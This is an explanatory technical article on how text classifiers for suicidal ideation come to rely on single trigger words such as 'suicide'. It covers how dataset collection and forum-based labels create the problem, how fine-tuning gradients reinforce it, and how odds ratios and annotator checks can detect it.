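# Keyword shortcuts in suicide-related text classifiers: how they arise, how to detect them and how to reduce them

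## What a suicide-related text classifier does, and what a keyword shortcut is

A suicide-related text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as a forum post or a chat message. Often there are only two labels, one for text that expresses suicidal ideation and one for text that does not. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan. Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned general patterns of a language and train it further on labelled examples.

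A recurring fault in these classifiers is the keyword shortcut, a rule that classifies a text only by whether it contains a word such as "suicide" or "self-harm". A model can learn this rule because such words are common in the texts that developers want to find. The shortcut causes false alarms on jokes and news reports, and a classifier that relies on it tends to miss people who describe their distress in other words.

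### Where people use them

Much of the published work is research on social media. Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, trained a classifier and ran it over about 7 million tweets from the United States to compare the daily volume of each kind of message, such as stories of recovery, with suicide deaths and calls to a helpline. *Public Surveillance of Social Media for Suicide Using Advanced Deep Learning Models* describes a project in Japan that began with 62 million tweets retrieved by keyword.

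Counselling services have a more immediate use for the technique. *PsyGUARD* (2024) presents an automated system for detecting suicidal ideation and assessing risk in text-based counselling, and *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* reports a model that predicts ideation from chats between a German crisis helpline and people aged 14 to 25. Moderators of public platforms also need help. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in South Korea one official and fewer than a thousand volunteers handle harmful suicide content, and that the work puts them under heavy mental stress. Companies also sell schools software that scans pupils' online activity for worrying words or phrases (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, 2025). Anthropic uses a small classifier on conversations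 with its chatbot Claude to bring up a banner with helpline details.

### From text to a decision

Metzler and colleagues built a typical classifier using BERT, a pretrained model from Google. BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes each word in a passage in relation to the others.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or emoji. The average tweet in their data had 25 tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, which in this version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. Twelve successive layers recompute every vector using the tokens on both sides of it. The resulting vectors are contextual, so "suicide" gets a different list of numbers in "career suicide" than in "a suicide in the family".

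BERT acquires this ability in pretraining. Its developers hid about 15% of the words in a large body of text and adjusted the network until it predicted them well from the remaining words. The network learns which texts signal suicide risk only later, in fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. Metzler and colleagues added an output layer with one output per label and adjusted all the network's parameters together on 2,049 of their 3,202 hand-labelled tweets. They used another 512 to choose settings and the remaining 641 for the final test.

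For a yes-or-no task, the output layer condenses the text to a single number z, the logit. In classifiers built on BERT, or on its retrained variant RoBERTa, z usually comes from the vector of a marker token that stands at the start of the text and serves as a summary of the whole. A fixed formula turns the logit into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12.

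To turn this probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, often 0.5, and the classifier flags every text that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, a study of classifiers for abusive language, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) point out that different uses call for different thresholds, so a good classifier should stay accurate over a wide range of them. The probability is the model's score for a label, learned from examples, and does not directly measure the chance that a person will come to harm.

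Contextual vectors help classifiers. Metzler and colleagues compared BERT with a model that only weighs how often words occur, and BERT's scores, averaged over six categories of tweet, were about 10% higher. But a network that can represent context may still base its output mostly on one token if that token predicted the label well enough in training.

### Four tasks that share a vocabulary

People use the phrase "suicide detection" for at least four different jobs, and a classifier can do one of them well and another badly.

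A classifier that finds text about suicide sorts by topic, and its negative examples are band names, film titles, metaphors and the like. Detecting suicidal ideation is a different task because it depends on what the author expresses. *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2019) defines it as using a person's writing, or other data about them, to determine whether they have suicidal thoughts. A newspaper report of a suicide is about the topic but doesn't show that the writer has suicidal thoughts.

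Metzler and colleagues trained models for tasks close to both recognising the topic of suicide and recognising suicidal ideation. BERT reached an F1 of 0.93 for tweets about actual suicide (F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms) and 0.55 for the category "suicidal ideation and attempts". The two scores are not directly comparable, because the lower one comes from a six-way choice, rests on only about 57 test tweets, and covers stories told in the third person as well as the first. Human coders were not much better than the models in most categories, so part of the difficulty lies in the tweets. Still, a model's score for recognising the topic does not show how well it recognises ideation.

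A classifier may also need to grade severity, because passive distress and active planning call for different responses. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. One of the three, a psychiatrist, graded each post as Indicator (no clear personal risk), Ideation, Behavior or Attempt. They then tested OpenAI's moderation service, which returns self-harm scores for a text. It separated the two upper levels from the two lower ones with an F1 of 0.860, but its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.395, and it put far too many posts in the top level. Neither score measures how well the service detects suicide-related text, because every post came from a forum devoted to suicide.

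Datasets can use the same names for their levels but define them differently. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025), a dataset of 14,613 Reddit posts, uses the same four names, but a post whose author reports having written a farewell note counts as Behavior there and as Attempt for Krishnan and colleagues.

The remaining task is to grade content by the harm it may do to people who see it. Park and colleagues use five categories: illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless and unrelated to suicide. A message that urges others towards suicide belongs in the most serious category even if its author is in no danger, while a prevention message counts as harmless. Krishnan and colleagues warn that the harmfulness of content and the risk to its author are not interchangeable, although detecting either is called suicide content detection.

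Everything that follows concerns the author's expressed ideation or risk, unless a study defines its label otherwise.

### When one word is enough

Nejadgholi and colleagues define the shortcut in terms of sufficiency. A concept is sufficient for a label if the label applies whenever the concept occurs. A classifier has learned a false sufficiency if it gives the positive label to every text that contains the concept, even though the concept does not guarantee the label. For a single trigger word w and a threshold t, this means that p(x) ≥ t for every text x that contains w.

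They distinguish this from what machine-learning researchers usually call a spurious correlation, where the feature has nothing to do with the label. For example, if most positive posts in a dataset happened to carry the same forum footer, a model that relied on the footer would have learned a spurious correlation. The word "suicide", however, is relevant to suicidal ideation, which makes the error harder to notice, because flagging a post for this word looks reasonable until somebody reads the sentence.

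Ji and colleagues noted in their review that models sometimes learn statistical clues without understanding what a person intends. More recently, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) wrote in *Beyond Accuracy* that depression, anxiety, relationship problems and hopelessness appear so often in the suicidal class of training data that a classifier may learn to treat them as sufficient for the label and ignore the rest of the text. They take this premise from earlier work; their own experiments examine how models represent such topics internally.

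The first six texts in the table are invented, and all contain the word "suicide". The seventh is an example of implicit ideation from *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025). The last column gives the output of a pure shortcut, which flags a text if and only if it contains that word.

| Text | About suicide? | Author expresses ideation? | Shortcut |
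|---|---|---|---|
| "I think about suicide most nights now." (disclosure) | yes | yes | flag, correct |
| "I'm worn out, but I'm not considering suicide." (denial) | yes | no | flag, wrong |
| "Wearing that shirt to the final is social suicide, lol." (joke) | no | no | flag, wrong |
| "The coroner has ruled the singer's death a suicide." (news) | yes | no | flag, wrong |
| "Suicide is preventable. Check on your friends today." (prevention) | yes | no | flag, wrong |
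| "My friend keeps mentioning suicide and I'm scared for her." (worry) | yes | no | flag, wrong |
| "The world would be better off without me" (disclosure without the word) | implicitly | yes | no flag, wrong |

The shortcut is right about five of the six sentences that contain the word if the task is to detect the topic, but about only one if the task is to detect ideation. Published label schemes are consistent with the negative labels here. Zheng and colleagues assign denials, posts about third parties and worry about another person to the level that means no suicidal risk, and *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of suicide-related memes, has a separate label for descriptions of someone other than the author. A helpline may well want to answer the worried friend's message, but a label for the author's own ideation is not suited to finding it.

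Such sentences are common. Metzler and colleagues randomly sampled 996 tweets from a pool collected with terms such as "suicide", "suicidal" and "killed himself". Only 6% were about personal experiences of suicidal ideation or attempts. About 34% were off-topic, 13% reported on particular suicides, 13% spread awareness of the problem and 7% dealt with prevention. The search terms included "kill himself" and "kill herself" but not "kill myself", which probably reduced the share of first-person disclosures. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, searched mainly for phrases that suggest intent, including "kill myself", and added tweets that named people whose suicides the press had reported. Even so, only 13% of their labelled tweets showed possible suicidal intent, while 30% were flippant remarks.

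### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no classifier has four possible outcomes for each text. A true positive is a text it flags correctly, and a false positive is a text it flags whose true label is negative. A true negative is a negative text it does not flag, and a false negative is a positive text it misses.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive. Recall is the share of truly positive texts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

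Suppose the seven texts above are mixed with 93 ordinary messages about football and homework, none of which contains the word or expresses ideation. The shortcut then produces 1 true positive, 5 false positives, 1 false negative and 93 true negatives.

- Accuracy, the share of all texts with the correct label, is 94/100, or 0.94.
- Precision is 1/6, or 0.17.
- Recall is 1/2, or 0.50.
- F1 for the positive label is 0.25.

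Accuracy looks excellent because most of the messages are easy to classify. Macro-F1 partly corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Here the F1 is 0.25 for the positive label and 0.97 for the negative label, so macro-F1 is (0.25 + 0.97) / 2, or 0.61.

The same calculation applies to Metzler and colleagues' random sample, where a rule that flagged every tweet as ideation would have a precision of about 0.06. Its recall would be 1.0, but that figure would be uninformative because the sample was collected by keyword and cannot include people who never used one.

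### A useful cue or a shortcut

A classifier with a keyword shortcut gives the word too much weight, but the word is still useful evidence. Burnap and colleagues cite a survey of young Twitter users in which having posted phrases such as "want to commit suicide" was strongly associated with a past suicide attempt, and "want to die" less strongly.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between using the word "suicide" as a cue and using it as a shortcut. Two classifiers each start at −3 and add or subtract points to reach the logit z. Both flag a text at a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. In the first, which uses the word as a cue, "suicide" adds 2 points, a first-person expression of not wanting to live adds 4, and a denial subtracts 4. In the second, which uses the shortcut, the word adds 7 points, the first-person expression adds only 1, and a denial subtracts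 only 1.

| Text | Word as a cue | Word as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with the word | z = 3, p = 0.95, flag | z = 5, p = 0.99, flag |
| News report with the word | z = −1, p = 0.27, no flag | z = 4, p = 0.98, flag |
| Denial with the word | z = −5, p = 0.01, no flag | z = 3, p = 0.95, flag |
| Disclosure without the word | z = 1, p = 0.73, flag | z = −2, p = 0.12, no flag |

The last row shows why false alarms and misses so often go together. A word that is enough by itself to trigger the label explains only the false alarms. The misses arise because the model relies so heavily on that word that it gives little weight to anything else a person might write. Someone who tests the two classifiers only on disclosures that contain the word will see 0.95 and 0.99, and may well prefer the one with the shortcut.

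In a real transformer, the effect of each token depends on its neighbours rather than being a fixed number of points. Models rely on a word to varying degrees, and few are as extreme as the one in the right-hand column. A denial may lower the score but not below the threshold, in which case the classifier responds to context and still gives the wrong answer.

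## Choosing labels and posts: how a dataset makes one word enough

How heavily a classifier relies on the word "suicide" depends a good deal on its training examples. If nearly every training text with the word has a positive label, and few positive texts lack it, a rule based on the word alone gets most of the training set right, so the model gains little from learning anything else. Developers can create this situation unintentionally through the way they find and label posts.

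### Searching for posts by keyword

Posts that express suicidal ideation are rare, so researchers often search for them by keyword. According to *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025), most existing studies built their datasets this way, which may leave gaps in coverage. How keyword search affects the labels depends on where the negative examples come from.

Suppose a team searches for "suicide" and "suicidal", keeps the 600 results that express ideation, and adds 600 negatives from a general stream of posts. Every positive then contains a search term, while almost no negative does. In *Robin*, DiPietro, Hazari and Vosoughi (2022) criticise Twitter datasets for this, arguing that models do extremely well on them because the researchers' search terms identify the suicidal tweets.

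*Reading Between the Signs* (2025), a study of posts by adolescents, comes close to this design. The researchers retrieved posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal", and annotators judged 569 of them positive and 138 negative. The final dataset has 1,438 negatives, so the other 1,300 came from elsewhere. Every positive had one of the tags, but apparently only about one negative in ten did. The model's input may not include the tags, but people who choose them probably use similar words in their posts.

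It is safer to take both classes from the same keyword search. For *Beyond text*, Nikmehr, Bilbao-Jayo and Almeida (2026) searched all of Reddit for 25 words and phrases and had two annotators read the results, which gave 82 suicidal and 90 non-suicidal posts. Every post contains a search term, so a classifier cannot separate the classes by checking whether one is present, although a particular phrase may still be more common in one class. Ji and colleagues describe a dataset of 10,288 tweets, also collected by keyword search, of which only 594 expressed suicidal ideation. Training a model on them would give it thousands of negative examples that contain a search term.

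But Nikmehr and colleagues acknowledge that searching by keyword probably gave them too many explicit statements and too few indirect ones. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* suggests how much a search can miss. The researchers looked for forms of "suicide", "kill" and "die" in the posts of 33 participants whom their model had correctly identified as at risk. Only one of the 72 uses they found was in a message directly about suicide. A typical example of the rest was "my back is killing me". A participant's raised risk doesn't mean that any given post expressed ideation, but a keyword search of these participants' posts would have returned almost nothing except idioms.

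### Labelling by forum

Reading thousands of posts takes a long time, so many researchers use a proxy label, which is based on a circumstance such as the forum where a post appeared. They label every post from r/SuicideWatch positive and every post from some other forum negative. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo, 2022), a review of 26 studies, describes one such dataset, with 116,037 posts from r/SuicideWatch and the same number from r/teenagers, a general forum for adolescents. Several of the studies below use versions of this dataset.

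Forum rules strengthen the link between explicit words and the label. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) followed users up to their first post in r/SuicideWatch. In that post, 84% of users explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute crisis, yet 87% of the same users had posted nothing explicitly suicidal before. r/SuicideWatch encourages people to describe such experiences, while moderators of r/depression, r/anxiety and similar forums filter out explicit disclosures.

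Choosing negatives from those neighbouring forums therefore solves only part of the problem. The SWMH dataset, for example, takes its 54,412 posts from r/SuicideWatch and four other forums where people discuss distress or mental illness. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) still uses the forum as the label. General sadness is a weaker clue in such data because it occurs in every forum, but explicit mentions of suicide remain a strong clue because the moderators have already sorted posts by them.

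Other researchers choose negative posts whose topics are much further from suicide. Hasan and Saquer (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, collected 37,821 posts, 18,566 of them from r/SuicideWatch and the rest from forums including r/socialanxiety, r/bipolar and r/geopolitics. To check the labels, they ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and saw terms such as "kill" and "want die" in the r/SuicideWatch groups. This confirms that the forum has a distinctive vocabulary, but not that each post expresses suicidal ideation. They also labelled 756 posts by hand and report close agreement.

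Descriptions of a dataset can change from one paper to the next. The 2024 paper describes forum labels and a hand-checked sample of 2%. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, Hasan et al. (2026) release a collection of the same size from the same three months, but write that two coders annotated all the posts. Anyone who trains on these posts should find out which description is right. The meaning of a label can change too. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* reuses the labels "suicide" and "non-suicide", which are based partly on the forum, as labels for depression risk.

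### Why a topic detector can score 97%

Models score highly on forum-labelled data. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning Models on Suicide Ideation Detection* uses 16,000 posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers, and reports 97% accuracy for BERT (the counts in its confusion matrix give 96.3%). Hasan and Saquer obtained 93.2% with RoBERTa.

A program that recognises only the topic could do as well. Suppose 98% of r/SuicideWatch posts and 2% of r/teenagers posts are about suicide or severe distress. A perfect topic detector would then match 98% of the labels. It could do this without distinguishing a disclosure from a denial or a news report, because the topic and the label disagree for so few texts in the test set.

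Simple models provide some evidence that topical words are enough to classify most of these posts. On the same 16,000 posts, a decision tree reached 88% using the weights of 5,000 terms, without their order. *CautionSuicide* (2024) removed punctuation and stop words (very common words that programs often discard) from the r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers data, and its neural network reached 94.3%. Lists of stop words usually include "I" and often "not", which are important for telling who is speaking and whether they are denying something.

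BERT's lead of about nine points over the decision tree means that it uses more information, but this could be context or just a wider range of topical words. Hasan and Saquer found that another type of neural network was only 54% to 77% accurate with fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, but more than 92% accurate with BERT's contextual vectors. This gap suggests that context helps, but they did not test a plain word-count model. Such models do well on other forum-labelled data, so the low scores may partly reflect how that network trained.

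There is also evidence against a pure keyword shortcut. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, BERT trained on r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers had a recall of 96.7% on ordinary test posts and 88.5% on 1,605 synthetic posts that express ideation only indirectly. A model that needed the word "suicide" could hardly have reached 88.5%. However, the synthetic set contains no negatives, so a program that flagged every text would have had a recall of 100%. The result therefore doesn't show whether BERT recognised suicidal ideation in these posts or only general distress.

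These datasets mostly lack hard negatives, which are texts with a negative label that resemble positive ones, such as jokes about suicide, news reports, posts by bereaved relatives and prevention messages. A few will turn up in r/teenagers by chance, but probably too few to affect training or the test score. Burnap and colleagues avoided this problem by giving such messages their own classes, as did Metzler and colleagues.

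The choice of non-suicidal posts also affects what researchers conclude about language. *Digital Detection of Suicidal Ideation*, a scoping review, reports that suicidal posts often contain "kill" and "die", while non-suicidal posts more often contain words like "happy". Some of that difference surely comes from how suicidal people write, but some must come from where researchers collected the non-suicidal posts. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, judged 13 of 18 studies to be at high risk of bias and none at low risk. They rated nine of the 18 at high risk for their choice of participants and data sources, mainly because the samples were highly selected or enriched with suicidal cases. Their review covers only models with psychological features, but forum-labelled datasets are also selected in this way.

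### Robin, a corpus collected without keywords

DiPietro and colleagues built Robin, a dataset of 1,104,711 Reddit posts, to avoid collecting posts by keyword and to include difficult negatives. The positives are 220,941 posts from r/SuicideWatch. The negatives come from 13 other forums, chosen partly because they contain flippant remarks about suicide, expressions of grief, messages of support, awareness campaigns or news.

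Each post's label still comes from the forum where it was posted. To test these labels, DiPietro and colleagues drew 500 posts from each class and asked five crowd workers per post whether its author was suicidal. The majority said no for 102 of the 500 "suicidal" posts and yes for 13 of the 500 others. If those rates hold for the whole corpus, about 45,000 posts are wrongly labelled suicidal and about 23,000 are wrongly labelled non-suicidal. However, the workers had no special training and spent about ten seconds on each post, and DiPietro and colleagues think some of the 102 could well be suicidal in the right context.

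BERT reached 97% accuracy on Robin, and logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs reached 94%. Accuracy makes both models look better than they are, because labelling every post negative would score 80%. The gap in F1 is wider, with 0.92 for BERT and 0.85 for logistic regression. The word-count model still does well on Robin, so the search terms can't have been the only reason such models succeeded on earlier datasets.

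BERT flagged 92% of the r/SuicideWatch posts, whereas the crowd workers considered only 80% of their sample suicidal. BERT probably matched the forum label more often than the human readers did in part because it had learned to recognise the forum, although the two samples differ and the workers may have missed some cases.

The results for bereavement are more worrying. BERT flagged 30% of posts from r/SuicideBereavement, a forum for people who have lost someone to suicide, and logistic regression flagged 39%. Robin contains only 3,305 such posts, or 0.3% of the total. A test set of 200,000 posts would have about 600, and BERT would wrongly flag about 180 of them. Those errors would lower its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not notice them.

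It is harder to judge how well BERT handles flippant remarks. BERT flagged only 0.2% of posts from r/tifu, a forum for stories about embarrassing mistakes and one of Robin's sources of flippancy. Robin assigned these categories to whole forums rather than individual posts, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the r/tifu posts mention suicide.

### Labels from a diagnosis, and Hassan's comparison

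Researchers can also use a self-reported diagnosis as a proxy label. They search for users who write that they have a condition such as depression, then label those users' posts as positive, including posts about unrelated topics such as lunch. This makes words such as "depression" and "diagnosed" more common in the positive class, unless the researchers remove the statements they used to find the users.

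*The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) tested whether the features of a text that predict such automatic labels differ from those that predict human labels. The task was to detect stress or psychological distress in 12,906 posts from four English datasets. Human annotators had labelled two of the datasets. The third took its labels from self-reported diagnoses, and the fourth from forums and keywords.

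Hassan trained linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, on separate channels of information. The lexical channel consists of 500 character sequences, three to five characters long, which capture words and parts of words. The style channel has 154 features, including sentence rhythm, punctuation, negation, and how often a text uses broad categories of words, such as emotion words. A third channel, based mostly on parts of speech, added little.

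The table gives the macro-F1 of each version. The last column is the change when Hassan added the lexical features to the style features.

| Dataset | Posts | Source of labels | Lexical | Style | Both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaddit (Reddit) | 715 | human annotators | 0.634 | 0.739 | 0.679 | −0.060 |
| Twitter-gold | 2,863 | human annotators | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.617 | −0.084 |
| Twitter-auto | 6,218 | self-reported diagnosis | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.567 | +0.063 |
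| Reddit-combi | 3,110 | forum or keyword | 0.611 | 0.681 | 0.658 | −0.023 |

The lexical features lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.072 on human labels (95% interval 0.052 to 0.092) but raised it by an average of 0.020 on automatic labels (0.007 to 0.033). Hassan concludes that surface vocabulary helps predict automatic labels, while human annotators respond more to how a person writes.

However, the average for automatic labels combines two opposite results. Lexical features improved performance on the Twitter posts labelled by diagnosis and somewhat reduced it on the Reddit posts labelled by forum or keyword. The Reddit set is more like an r/SuicideWatch dataset, so the study supports the suspicion about diagnosis labels better than the one about forum labels.

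Hassan also compared the advantage of style over lexical features under the two kinds of label:

(style − lexical, human labels) − (style − lexical, automatic labels)

The result was 0.047 across all four datasets and 0.058 for the two Twitter datasets alone, so the difference between Reddit and Twitter cannot fully explain it.

These differences may have other causes. Hassan removed stress keywords from Twitter-gold, which would make lexical features less useful there no matter who assigned the labels. Nobody measured how well that dataset's annotators agreed. The study's very small p-values, such as p < 0.0001 for the drop on human labels, come from repeatedly resampling posts within the same four datasets, so they give little indication of what would happen on a new dataset. A more conservative permutation check, which estimates how often rearranged results would show a similar pattern,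 gave p = 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The study is also about stress, and its main results come from linear models, which cannot adjust a feature's weight to its context as a transformer can. MentalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on mental-health text, scored 0.801 on Dreaddit, higher than any of Hassan's channels. The study's result is a reason to examine where labels come from, but it doesn't show that a transformer trained on human labels will ignore trigger words, or that one trained on forum labels must depend on them.

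### Counting words by label before training

A developer can look for the problem before training by counting, for each trigger word, how many positive and negative posts contain it. The odds ratio summarises the four counts:

odds ratio = (positives with the word × negatives without it) / (positives without the word × negatives with it)

A value of 1 means the word is unrelated to the label, and a high value means it is strongly associated with the positive label. If one of the counts is zero, adding 0.5 to all four keeps the ratio finite. The odds ratio doesn't depend on the proportion of positives in the dataset, so developers can use it to compare a balanced training set with a sample from deployment, where positives are usually rare.

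The table uses invented numbers for a dataset with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative posts. In the last row, the developer has replaced 290 ordinary negative posts with jokes, news reports, denials and bereavement posts that contain the word "suicide".

| Word | Positives with it | Negatives with it | Odds ratio | Positives without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tired" | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) | 1.4 | 800 |
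| "depression" | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) | 3.9 | 700 |
| "suicide" | 600 (60%) | 10 (1%) | 148.5 | 400 |
| "suicide", after the change | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) | 3.5 | 400 |

Before the change, 98% of the posts with "suicide" are positive, and a rule that looks only for this word labels 79.5% of the dataset correctly. After the change, these figures fall to 67% and 65%, so a model has to use the rest of the post to do well.

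The number of counterexamples matters as much as the ratio. Training on negatives that contain "suicide" helps the model avoid false alarms, and training on positives without the word helps it find people who express themselves differently. If a dataset has only ten negatives that contain "suicide", an 80/10/10 split for training, validation and testing leaves about one in the test set. A model could misclassify that post with almost no effect on its score.

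Developers should remove duplicates first, count each post once however often it repeats the word, and include related forms such as "suicidal". They should count posts from each source separately, because if all 300 counterexamples came from a bereavement forum, the model might learn to recognise that forum's style and still flag jokes.

No single odds ratio is safe for every use. In *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records*, "suicidal" was 2.5 times as frequent in the clinical notes of suicidal patients as in those of the comparison group. This is a ratio of word frequencies, not an odds ratio, but it suggests that the word can be a modest cue when all the texts come from similar records. The best guide to a suitable odds ratio is a hand-labelled sample from the service or platform where the classifier will be used. Adding hard negatives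 far beyond their share in that sample could turn "suicide" into evidence for the negative label, and the classifier might then miss open disclosures.

### Checking agreement on texts with the word

Counts like these are only as good as the labels, and labels are least certain where a trigger word occurs in an ambiguous sentence. Researchers commonly measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

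kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Developers should calculate it separately for the keyword slice, the texts that contain a given trigger word, because high agreement on easy texts can hide disagreement on difficult ones. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 posts, disagree on 35, and each mark about 15% as positive. Kappa is then 0.86. If 25 of the disagreements fall among the 100 posts that contain "suicide", and each annotator marks about half of those posts positive, kappa for the slice is only 0.50.

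Published agreement between annotators varies widely for posts found through suicide-related terms. The two annotators in *Reading Between the Signs* had a kappa of 0.66 on 100 tagged posts before they settled their differences by discussion. Nikmehr and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95, with four disagreements in 176 posts. In *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums*, psychiatrists who labelled posts from r/SuicideWatch agreed 93% of the time before they resolved conflicts, but this figure, unlike kappa, is not corrected for chance agreement.

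Two annotators can both react to the word "suicide" and make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. Before labelling starts, written guidelines should therefore settle how to label denials, jokes and worry about another person. Developers should also keep a record of the posts annotators disagree on. Nikmehr and colleagues dropped the four posts their annotators disagreed on. This makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes the most ambiguous cases from the dataset, and a classifier in use will have to label posts like those.

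## What fine-tuning does with a word that predicts the label

Fine-tuning changes BERT only to reduce its errors on the training labels. If a keyword already predicts those labels, the network may make little use of the difference between a joke and a disclosure, even when its vectors distinguish the two.

### How much one word tells the model

In the invented dataset from the odds-ratio example, "suicide" occurs in 60% of the 1,000 positive posts and 1% of the 1,000 negative ones. The likelihood ratio compares the two rates:

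likelihood ratio = 0.60 / 0.01 = 60

The odds that a post with the word is positive equal the odds before seeing the word multiplied by this ratio. The classes are balanced, so the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 60 to 1, which is a probability of 60/61, or 98.4%. The logit z is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a model that used only this word should output z = ln 60, or about 4.1, for every post that contains it.

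The absence of the word is much weaker evidence than its presence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40, which gives log-odds of −0.9 and a probability of 28.8%.

In this dataset, a post that contains the word has a 98.4% probability of being positive. On a platform where 1% of posts are positive, the probability would be only 38%, even if the word were as common in each class as it is here.

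### What the loss still pushes the model to learn

Fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a post with label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and predicted probability p, this is

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the logit, which shows how strongly a post pushes z up or down, is simply

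gradient = p − y

Training raises the logit when its gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. Each parameter's gradient is the logit's gradient multiplied by that parameter's effect on the logit. When p is already close to y, the post therefore contributes very little to the network's training, whatever else it contains.

The table shows the gradients for a model that has learned only the word.

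| Posts | Number | p | Gradient per post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "suicide" | 600 | 0.984 | −0.016 | −9.8 |
| Negative, with "suicide" | 10 | 0.984 | +0.984 | +9.8 |
| Positive, without it | 400 | 0.288 | −0.712 | −285 |
| Negative, without it | 990 | 0.288 | +0.288 | +285 |

Before training, p was about 0.5 for every post, so each positive post had a gradient of −0.5. For positive posts containing the word, the gradient has now shrunk by 97%. If half of these 600 posts also contain a first-person wish to die, the combined size of their gradients has fallen from 150 to about 5, so the model now learns much less from them about that expression.

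The gradients from the ten negatives that contain the word now cancel those from the 600 positives, so the word's weight stops changing. To do better on these posts, the network has to find something that separates the ten from the rest, such as negation, a different speaker, the past tense or irony. Only the ten negatives each still produce a large gradient towards learning such a feature.

The loss on each counterexample is 4.1, about 250 times the loss on a positive post with the word, so the counterexamples do affect fine-tuning. But there are only ten of them. With batches of 32 posts, one pass through the data takes 63 updates, and at least 53 of those include no counterexample. The network can also classify the ten posts correctly without learning a general rule. It may memorise them or rely on an incidental word from the news reports, such as "coroner".

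The 400 positives without the word "suicide" still produce large gradients, so the model keeps learning from them. However, if the other negatives are about games and homework, words such as "hopeless" and "worthless" will be enough to separate most of these positives from them. The model may then rely on a wider set of distress words and still not detect who is speaking.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains this effect mathematically. One feature "starves" another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model, a setting very different from fine-tuning BERT.

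In an experiment in the same paper, a slight change to the data was enough to make a small network ignore an informative feature. The network had to separate two groups of points in a plane, and both coordinates were informative. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones in the same class.

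### Evidence from other language tasks

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In their simplest example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

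Position and shape both gave the correct answer for every training picture and every test picture drawn the same way, so the network could not learn from the data which rule its developers wanted. The same is true of a suicide dataset in which the word and the label almost always agree. A random split preserves that agreement in the training and test sets, and in the validation set that developers use to decide when to stop training.

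Much of the evidence on text comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Doing this properly requires both sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentences of SNLI, a standard dataset. It labelled 67% of the pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

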